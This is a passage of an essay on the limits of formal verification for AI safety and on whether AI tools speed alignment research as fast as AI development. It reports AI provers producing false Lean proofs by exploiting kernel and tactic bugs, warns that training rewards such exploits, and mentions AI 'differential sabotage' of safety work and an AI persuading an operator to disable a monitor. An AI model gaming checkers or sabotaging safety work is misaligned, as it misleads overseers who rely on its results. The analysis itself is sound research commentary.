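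General AI models also can't replace the nonprofit that ARIA cancelled. It was supposed to set an example of careful governance and take over the programme's software when the other teams finished in 2027. Ammann's thesis now lists maintenance of the tools after the programme ends as one of the questions ARIA still has to answer.

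## What a machine-checked proof leaves unproved

ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award because it expected AI companies to make proofs cheap. Even if anyone could get a Lean proof of any provable statement for a few dollars, somebody would still have to write the statement. The proof would show only that the statement follows from the definitions, not that it was the right one to prove.

### A sorting program that doesn't sort

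Here is a complete Lean program with a proof about it:

```
def badSort (input : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (input : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (badSort input) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a "sorting" program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that, whatever the input, each number in the output is no larger than any number after it. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so the theorem is true and the proof takes one step.

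The specification needs another requirement to connect the output with the input, and it's easy to choose one that is too weak:

- If the output must be as long as the input, a program that returns a list of zeros passes.
- If it must also contain every number in the input, a program can turn 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3, 3.
- If it must be a rearrangement of the input, only a program that really sorts the numbers passes.

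Even the last version sets no time limit. It allows a program that tries every rearrangement of the list until it finds one that is in order, and a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion rearrangements.

Everybody knows what a sorted list looks like, so somebody would soon notice these mistakes. Others are harder to see. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose a bank stores balances as natural numbers and requires that a balance minus a withdrawal is never negative. Every withdrawal meets that requirement, even one larger than the balance, so proving it doesn't show that the bank prevents overdrafts.

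Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mistakes in five problem collections used to test AI provers. Their programs checked about 10,000 Lean statements and produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Half of those cases involved axioms in a single collection, and the total counts several versions of the same problems separately, so it isn't an error rate.

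Mistakes in a test's statements can make it harder as well as easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that two AI provers had failed to prove because they were unprovable as written. After the corrections, one prover proved three of them and the other proved two.

Some of the trouble comes from badly written Lean. If an author misspells a name, Lean's default settings may treat the misspelling as a new variable, and the file still compiles. Two equivalent definitions can also differ greatly in how easy they are to work with. One collection originally spelled out what a "perfect set" is, and a later version used Mathlib's definition, which comes with many more ready-made results. A mathematician would switch between the two freely, but in Lean somebody first has to prove them equivalent.

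AI provers can expose a weak statement by finding an easy proof of it. Harmonic's Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős had intended, and according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof. If the proof had been long and difficult, people would have had less reason to suspect the statement.

### How much work is left

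Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that formal proof is still very worthwhile. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line to state and hundreds of pages to prove, so a person who checks only the statement has far less work. Miranda accepts that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all", but thinks people can handle checking the statement, and that even love could in principle be expressed mathematically.

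Fermat's Last Theorem is about the most favourable example, because its statement needs only whole numbers and powers. Software is a less favourable case. The top-level specification of the seL4 kernel had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. Checking that specification means reading far less than the proof, but not much less than the program.

A specification can also leave something out. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, an article about &Truth and other verification startups, that a program's designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it.

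Someone who formalises Fermat's Last Theorem can compare the Lean version with a statement that mathematicians have agreed on for centuries, but someone who formalises a new theory of agency has no agreed statement to compare theirs with.

### Faults in Lean itself

Miranda's argument also requires a kernel that people can trust without reading the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

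Only a few months earlier, people had found several ways to make Lean accept false proofs. Such faults matter more for AI provers than for mathematicians, who rarely try to exploit them. In reinforcement learning, a prover is rewarded whenever the software accepts a proof, including one that exploits a fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open-weight model, relied on a bug that let one of Lean's proof-search commands report success without the normal kernel check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

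The kernel had faults too. The worst kind lets it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which every theorem follows. On 22 July, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed one such fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody has proved it. The disproof had no visible gaps, but it depended on another kernel fault. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), this fault could get past even Comparator, the program that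 Adamczewski and Bloom used to guard against cheating.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Leonardo de Moura as saying that the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. An ordinary proof would not trigger the fault. But the false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

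Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five faults that could let a false proof through, including the two from July. Two of the five affected Comparator users. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed more faults on 21 August. OpenAI's internal models had produced false proofs based on two of these, and nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of them. The release notes don't make clear whether OpenAI had asked its models to look for faults or the models found them while trying to prove something else.

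Other faults lay outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept because of a fault in how it handled text. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

The AI progress that makes proofs easier to produce also helps people find and repair faults in the checker, which is another capabilities spillover. The immediate risk from these faults is modest for a small research group that runs an AI prover on its own lemmas, because it can update Lean and use more than one checker. The risk is greater for a company that trains a model on millions of Lean problems, because the training may reward the model for exploiting any fault it finds.

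Lean's developers are trying to make outside checking routine. In its plan for September 2026 to February 2027, Lean FRO promises to include Comparator with Lean and to add a single command that rechecks a project with every kernel Lean FRO distributes, including new ones that other people have written. Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* publicly tests different checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept.

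Using several checkers is much safer than using one only if their faults are unrelated, as with the ten papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example. The kernel fault behind the Collatz disproof also affected another checker, lean4lean, because the relevant part of lean4lean was copied from the official design.

A sound proof can also fail to cover everything a program depends on. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. *who watches the watchers* reports that testing then found a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked correctly. The seL4 team stated explicitly that their 2009 proof assumed the same of the compiler and the hardware.

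### From programs to the behaviour of AI

The assumptions grow much larger when the subject is an AI system acting in the world. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme drew on a scheme that its first director, davidad, set out with Joar Skalse and many others in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The scheme has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
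- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

AI provers can help with the verifier by searching for a proof, which a kernel can then check. Coding agents can help write the other two parts, the world model and the safety specification, but a kernel can't check whether the world model matches the world.

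A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the verifier proves that, in the world model, the probability of a disaster is at most δ. Let m be the probability that the model is wrong in some way that makes the proof irrelevant. If we assume the worst in that case, then

P(disaster) ≤ (1 − m)·δ + m

With δ at one in a million and m at one in a hundred, the bound is about one in a hundred. A better prover that reduced δ to one in a billion would hardly change the bound. To reduce m, people have to measure and test the real system.

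The specification involves value judgments. Ammann suggests, for example, limiting how likely a system is to cause harm compared with doing nothing. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable, and the people affected may disagree. She treats this as a problem for social scientists as well as engineers.

### What people can prove about a neural network

A neural network is hard to verify even when the specification is simple. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between 0 and 1. Two units each pass x on unchanged, and the output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. A crude verifier that tracks only the range of each unit would use 0 to 1 for both and bound the output between −1 and 1.

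The verifier can get a tighter bound by cutting the input range in half and examining each half separately. Within each half, the two units can differ by at most 0.5, so the output must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With n pieces, it must lie between −1/n and 1/n. But if a network has d inputs and the verifier cuts each into n pieces, there are n^d cases to examine. Practical tools need fewer cases because they track how units depend on one another and split only where necessary, but the number can still grow exponentially.

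*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett (now a co-founder of &Truth) and colleagues, is an early success. They proved properties of networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For example, they proved that within certain ranges of distance and speed, the networks they tested would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as distance and speed. The specification was also easy to write, because the inputs and the possible advice already had exact meanings.

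Verifiers can sometimes handle much larger networks if the property is narrow. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. In 2022 it included VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 138 million weights. Most such tests concern robustness. For an image x and a small number ε, the property is that the network gives the same label to every image x′ with

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

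The VGG-16 tests ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values in the image. The tools have improved since then, but whatever the size of the network, a proof of this property doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't cover a photograph of the same object from another angle.

Some language models have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16, which is part of why they are hard to verify. Verification also requires a formula for the property being proved. "No pixel changes by more than ε" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has one for whether a paragraph is deceptive, so even a verifier that could handle the largest models could not prove that they are honest.

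A different approach uses interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's weights are doing. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, who led Theorem's textbook translation, and colleagues trained very small networks built like language models to find the largest number in a short list. They then used interpretability to prove lower bounds on how often the networks were right.

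The obvious proof runs the network on every possible list. Even with 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network finds the answer. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more of this understanding, and that more accurate explanations gave better bounds.

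The researchers also ran into a problem that would get worse in larger networks. An explanation usually leaves a small error in each part of the network. These errors may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up, and the resulting bound can be too weak to be useful. Easier theorem proving doesn't remove this problem, because solving it requires a better explanation of the network.

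### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson mainly criticizes the world model. He argues that formal proofs work on systems with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set, so a proof would at best be about a rough approximation of the world. Even with perfect rules, he says, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for the proof to apply.

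To prove that a machine making DNA to order will never produce anything harmful, you would have to model what any DNA sequence might do inside a human body. Nobody can do that, even with a perfect theorem prover.

One reply is to prove only that the machine's software refuses every sequence that isn't on an approved list, which is ordinary software verification. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, but the proof would no longer depend on a model of the body.

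Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI also answer that a world model can be useful without being exact. If a model of a power grid allows demand to take any value between two limits, a proof covers every pattern of demand within those limits, and nobody has to predict which one will occur. Engineers similarly design bridges with a margin for loads they can't predict. But wider limits make the proof harder to get. If the model allows every conceivable surge, there may be no controller that can prevent blackouts.

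Ammann also plans for the possibility that the model is wrong. While a system runs, a monitor would compare observations with the model and warn people of any mismatch, and some systems would have a backup controller. This should work fairly well when a problem, such as a drifting voltage, shows up in the measurements early enough for somebody to act. It would help much less against an AI system that persuades an operator to switch the monitor off.

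Dickson also objects that a buyer can't tell from a proof whether a physical machine matches its description. A program's proof can be sent with the program, but somebody has to inspect a machine, and keep inspecting it. Ammann accepts a version of this objection, agreeing that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. She thinks cryptography and supply-chain security can help but need a lot of adapting.

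Dickson also doubted that AI progress would make much difference to these problems before it was too late. Provers have improved so much since 2024 that this now looks too pessimistic about proofs. But he worried mostly about modelling and measurement, and results in Lean are weak evidence about those.

The most hopeful reply is that AI can help with specifications too, as ARIA intends its new tools to do. Much of this is general language work, so companies have reasons to make AI better at it. Some of this help already comes by accident, as when Claude found a counterexample to the Washington student's theorem about rounding.

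Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models 92 problems, each written in both ordinary language and Lean, and asked about six types of mismatch between the two versions. GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the real errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct, so an expert would have had to read about four warnings to find each real error. It did best when the Lean version used the wrong definition or left out a condition, and much worse when the condition was there but meant something slightly different. Newer models may well do better.

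That test was possible because each problem had an original version in ordinary language, and people had already identified many of the errors. A specification for an AI system may have no such original. If people can't say exactly what they want an assistant to refuse, or disagree about how much blackout risk to accept, an AI tool can show them awkward cases they hadn't considered, but they still have to decide what the specification should require.

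## How much a free tool speeds up a field, and whether it comes in time

Deciding what to prove can take most of a project's time, and a better prover doesn't shorten that part. Suppose a tool can do a share p of the work, and does it s times as fast as people did. If the project used to take a year, the rest of the work still takes 1 − p years, and the tool's share now takes p/s years. The project therefore goes faster by a factor of

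1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Nobody seems to have measured p for agent foundations or formal verification, so these figures are only illustrative:

| Share of the work the tool can do (p) | Tool 50 times as fast | Tool that takes no time at all | Tool 50 times as fast, and everything else takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.24 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
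| 80 percent | 4.6 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

Agent foundations might be close to the 20 percent row, since finding the right definitions seems to be most of the work. Verifying a program that already has a good specification might be close to the 80 percent row. The proof was about nine-tenths of the work on seL4, though a prover might not have been able to do all of that, because somebody also had to work out which invariants to prove. Guaranteed-safe AI probably lies between the two rows, since its researchers also have to build models of the world.

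The share p refers to how people spent their time before they had the tool. In the 80 percent case, the work the tool speeds up shrinks to about 7 percent of the researchers' time, and the other 93 percent goes to what used to be a fifth of their work. They may well feel that the tool hardly helps with their real problems, even though they are getting more than four times as much done.

The formula assumes that a field needs proofs and definitions in fixed proportions. That may be too strict. If proofs cost almost nothing, a researcher could take twenty rough definitions, prove what follows from each, and do less thinking beforehand. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when more of one input can't make up at all for less of another. For any σ other than 1, the speed-up becomes

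((1 − p) + p·s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

which is the first formula again when σ = 0. With σ at 0.5 and the tool 50 times as fast, the speed-ups rise from 1.24 to about 1.5 and from 4.6 to about 10. So flexibility helps, but it helps most where the tool could already do most of the work. With p at 0.2, even an instant prover wouldn't get the field past 1.6.

### What is worth paying for

Once an agenda with p at 0.2 has a fast prover, paying for a better one would gain it almost nothing, but halving the time everything else takes would double its speed. Money therefore does more good spent on the complements: definitions, specifications, libraries and people.

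Economists have found the same pattern in whole economies. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, rapidly improving machines take over most tasks, but the tasks left to people still hold back output, and growth accelerates very slowly.

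Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, and traces much of the disagreement to how general-purpose AI will be. This is a good objection for industries, which can often redesign a product to avoid whatever is expensive. Some research can also change its approach, and critics commenting on Altair's post would like agent foundations to become more experimental. But it's harder to work around a missing definition when nobody can say what would replace it.

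The economics of general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, also bears on who should build the complements. Improving such a technology makes new uses worth developing, which in turn makes the technology worth improving further. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992) that if the technology's developers and those who develop uses for it deal with each other only as buyer and seller, both will innovate "too little, too late". Each side also has trouble forecasting what the other will develop, which can slow both down.

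No AI company will study the needs of a few theorists to win their $100 subscriptions. ARIA's plan to supply AI companies with training tasks is an attempt to build a closer relationship with them. Researchers in agent foundations could do something similar for little money by putting their open problems into Lean, as people have done with the Erdős problems, and hoping that developers use them as tests. They could only do this for problems they can already state.

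Complements also take time to build. In the growth model of *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general-purpose technology prompts people to invest in its complements. Output grows slowly or even falls until enough of them exist, and then the gains arrive. New AI models appear every few months, so it matters whether a complement still works with the next one. A definition in Lean should work with any future prover, apart from some maintenance as Lean changes, but software that compensates for one model's weaknesses may be useless within a year.

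### How much AI speeds up AI development

AI companies probably gain more from these tools than almost anyone, because so much of their work is programming and running experiments that have a score. They also get the best models before anyone else.

*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

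Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate them. The ratings are suspect because Claude was judging its own work. A task that Claude leads may also still take a lot of a person's time, so the 26 percent can't serve as a value for p.

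METR published an outside check in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate from test scores was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

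The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the tests cover work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

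Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. The redactions are a reasonable precaution, but they also keep alignment researchers from learning which complements made the tools so useful.

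Staff who used the best internal model claimed in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff are right, the company as a whole might move only twice as fast. By the formula, that would happen if AI sped up about 55 percent of the work 12-fold and left the rest unchanged. Anthropic describes two limits on its overall speed: people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and staff have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

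Speed can also overstate how much a tool helps. In a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished how much faster people work from how much more valuable their work becomes. If AI makes a task very quick, people do more of it, including work that wasn't worth doing before. For example, a theorist with a free prover could easily prove many lemmas that nobody needs.

### Gaining and still falling behind

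Every field can use a free tool, but some gain more from it than others. Suppose the table's two fields used to move at the same pace. In ten years with a prover 50 times as fast, one does what would have taken it about 12 years, and the other does 46 years' worth. The slower field is faster than it was, but it now moves at about a quarter of the other's speed. Students and funders who compare the two may think the slower field is in decline, which is one way useful tools could narrow the range of subjects scientists study.

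For alignment, the most important comparison is with AI development. Suppose an agenda has to be ready for some very capable kind of AI that would be T years away at the old pace. If AI progress speeds up AI development by a factor g and the agenda by a factor h, only T/g years remain, and in that time the agenda does

h·T / g

years of work, measured at its old pace. The agenda comes out ahead only if h is greater than g. Let T be ten years and take METR's estimate of 2 for g at face value. An agenda with h = 1.24 gets through 6.2 years of work before the deadline, so it has gained a tool and lost nearly four years. An agenda with h = 4.6 gets through 23.

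This is a serious problem for the spillover proposal, because the same progress that gives agent foundations better provers also shortens its deadline. The calculation is crude, since T is a guess and a theory may help before anyone finishes it. It also treats the speed-ups as constant, but METR thinks AI development may accelerate further.

### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasts differ on how much time remains. Anthropic says the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, and that in 2027 AI could manage tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, a "naive extrapolation" gives less than a year until AI can build its own successors without people. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Zvi adds that the estimates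 could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next twelve months but has little confidence in that finding.

Even people who distrust AI companies have reason to give these forecasts some weight, because cautious forecasters have recently guessed too low. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

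There are also reasons to expect slower progress. Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls because good research judgement needs a new idea, or because chips and electricity run short, though it considers this unlikely. Infobae mentions METR's caveat that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look more dramatic than it was. Jones's fastest scenario has economic growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent. But economic growth could lag far behind automated research, so an alignment agenda could run out of time well before 2040 even if Jones is right.

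An agenda with ten years of work left at its old pace would need about eight more years with h = 1.24 and a little over two with h = 4.6. Even the faster agenda would finish after March 2028 if it started in late 2026.

In past cases, the delay between a new tool and its results ranged from under a year with Kinect to eight years with graphics cards. Duclaux and colleagues needed only about two months, but most of their definitions already existed. If the fast forecasts are right, an agenda can probably use commercial tools in time only if its definitions and people are ready now. If the slow forecasts are right, it could still use them in time after a delay like that of neural networks.

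### Waiting for better tools

Waiting for better tools can save work. Claude improved between the Galois trial in 2025 and the Washington student's project a year later, so a group that had spent those months writing proofs by hand could reasonably doubt that the effort was worthwhile. ARIA avoided wasting effort on a much larger scale when it cancelled its machine-learning award.

But a group that starts now can switch to a better tool when one arrives, so waiting saves labour without bringing the result any sooner. Suppose a perfect prover will exist in three years, and a project has ten years of work left:

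- With p = 0.2, a group that waits still has eight years of other work to do and finishes after eleven years. A group that does the other work first finishes after eight.
- With p = 0.8, a group that waits finishes after five years. A group that does the other work first finishes after three, as soon as the prover arrives.

In both cases, it makes sense to work on the definitions and specifications now and put off the long proofs. Researchers would still need to do some proofs early, preferably short ones that test an idea, because people often discover that a definition is wrong when a proof fails.

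A stronger argument for waiting is that AI may learn to do the other work too. Anthropic suggests that AI might eventually acquire research taste, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked. As evidence, it picked 129 moments when its researchers had led a session in an unhelpful direction and asked various models for a better next step. A separate copy of Claude judged the answers. The best model from November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best model by April 2026.

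This test was much easier than it sounds, because Anthropic had chosen moments when the person did badly. On another 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The sessions were about problems such as crashing training runs, where somebody eventually finds out what went wrong, so good judgement there may not carry over to definitions of agency. If it does, p for agent foundations could rise towards 1 within a few years, and most work that people do in the field now would prove slow and expensive.

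### Keeping people in the field

Even then, somebody would have to recognise a good answer. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, absorb it and apply it depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite earlier findings that firms that do their own research are better at using other people's. So research can give a firm both its own results and the ability to understand what others discover.

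An alignment agenda could be similar. A researcher who has spent years finding out why definitions fail is more likely to notice when an AI system proposes a bad one. This ability disappears when a team breaks up, as MIRI's did, and new funding can't quickly restore it. CIFAR helped preserve similar expertise among neural network researchers.

Keeping a few researchers is also cheap. Assuming $200,000 a year for each, the eight whom McAleese counted would cost $1.6 million a year, and ARIA's cancelled award would have funded them for more than a decade. Until better tools arrive, they could write definitions in Lean and collect unpublished results for testing AI assistants.

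However, Cohen and Levinthal were writing about firms, which eventually learn from their customers whether their knowledge is useful. A small theoretical field can keep its people and its mistakes for a long time. MIRI's leaders knew the work well and still expected too little from it. So preserving expertise is worth the money only if a funder thinks the theory has some real chance of mattering, though that chance needn't be very high because the sums are small.

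### Steering AI effort towards safety

Funders and companies can also try to change which work gets the most from AI. Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It applies here because h has to exceed g, and people can try to raise h or lower g.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* applies this idea to AI labour. The title refers to any strategy that relies heavily on future AI systems to make civilisation better at handling AI. Besides alignment research, his examples include automating tests of dangerous abilities, assessing arguments that a system is safe, and forecasting. Forecasting suits AI especially well because people can eventually check a forecast against what happened.

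*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps build more capable AI, which helps even more. In the other, more capable AI helps people make AI safe. The danger is that the first loop runs much faster than the second. Commercial demand drives the first automatically, whereas somebody has to decide to use AI labour for safety.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how one company divides its AI labour. In a sample week in July, safety work got about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 percent of the part that AI agents used, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true shares may be higher. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than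 training a leading model. Agent foundations research needs almost none, so a tiny change in these shares could give it all the AI labour it could use.

More AI labour won't help much, though, if nobody can judge the results. Carlsmith also worries about "differential sabotage", in which AI systems deliberately do worse on safety work than on other work. AI systems capable enough to help might also be able to act dangerously on their own. He adds practical worries about time and political will. The forum essay *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* describes automated alignment more bluntly, as giving crucial science to "highly unreliable intelligent systems" and hoping for the best.

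Left to themselves, people will probably use AI on safety problems where results can be scored, such as the ones on which Chen and colleagues tested their agents. Progress on those problems matters, but this focus could still leave agent foundations behind both AI development and other safety research.

The other possibility is to reduce g by slowing AI development. Anthropic writes that having the option to slow or pause would be good for the world, partly so that alignment research could keep up. It expects it would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A slowdown would most help agendas that gain little from AI tools. In the earlier example, if development returned to its old pace and researchers kept the prover, those working on the agenda with h = 1.24 would complete 12.4 years of work before the deadline instead of 6.2.
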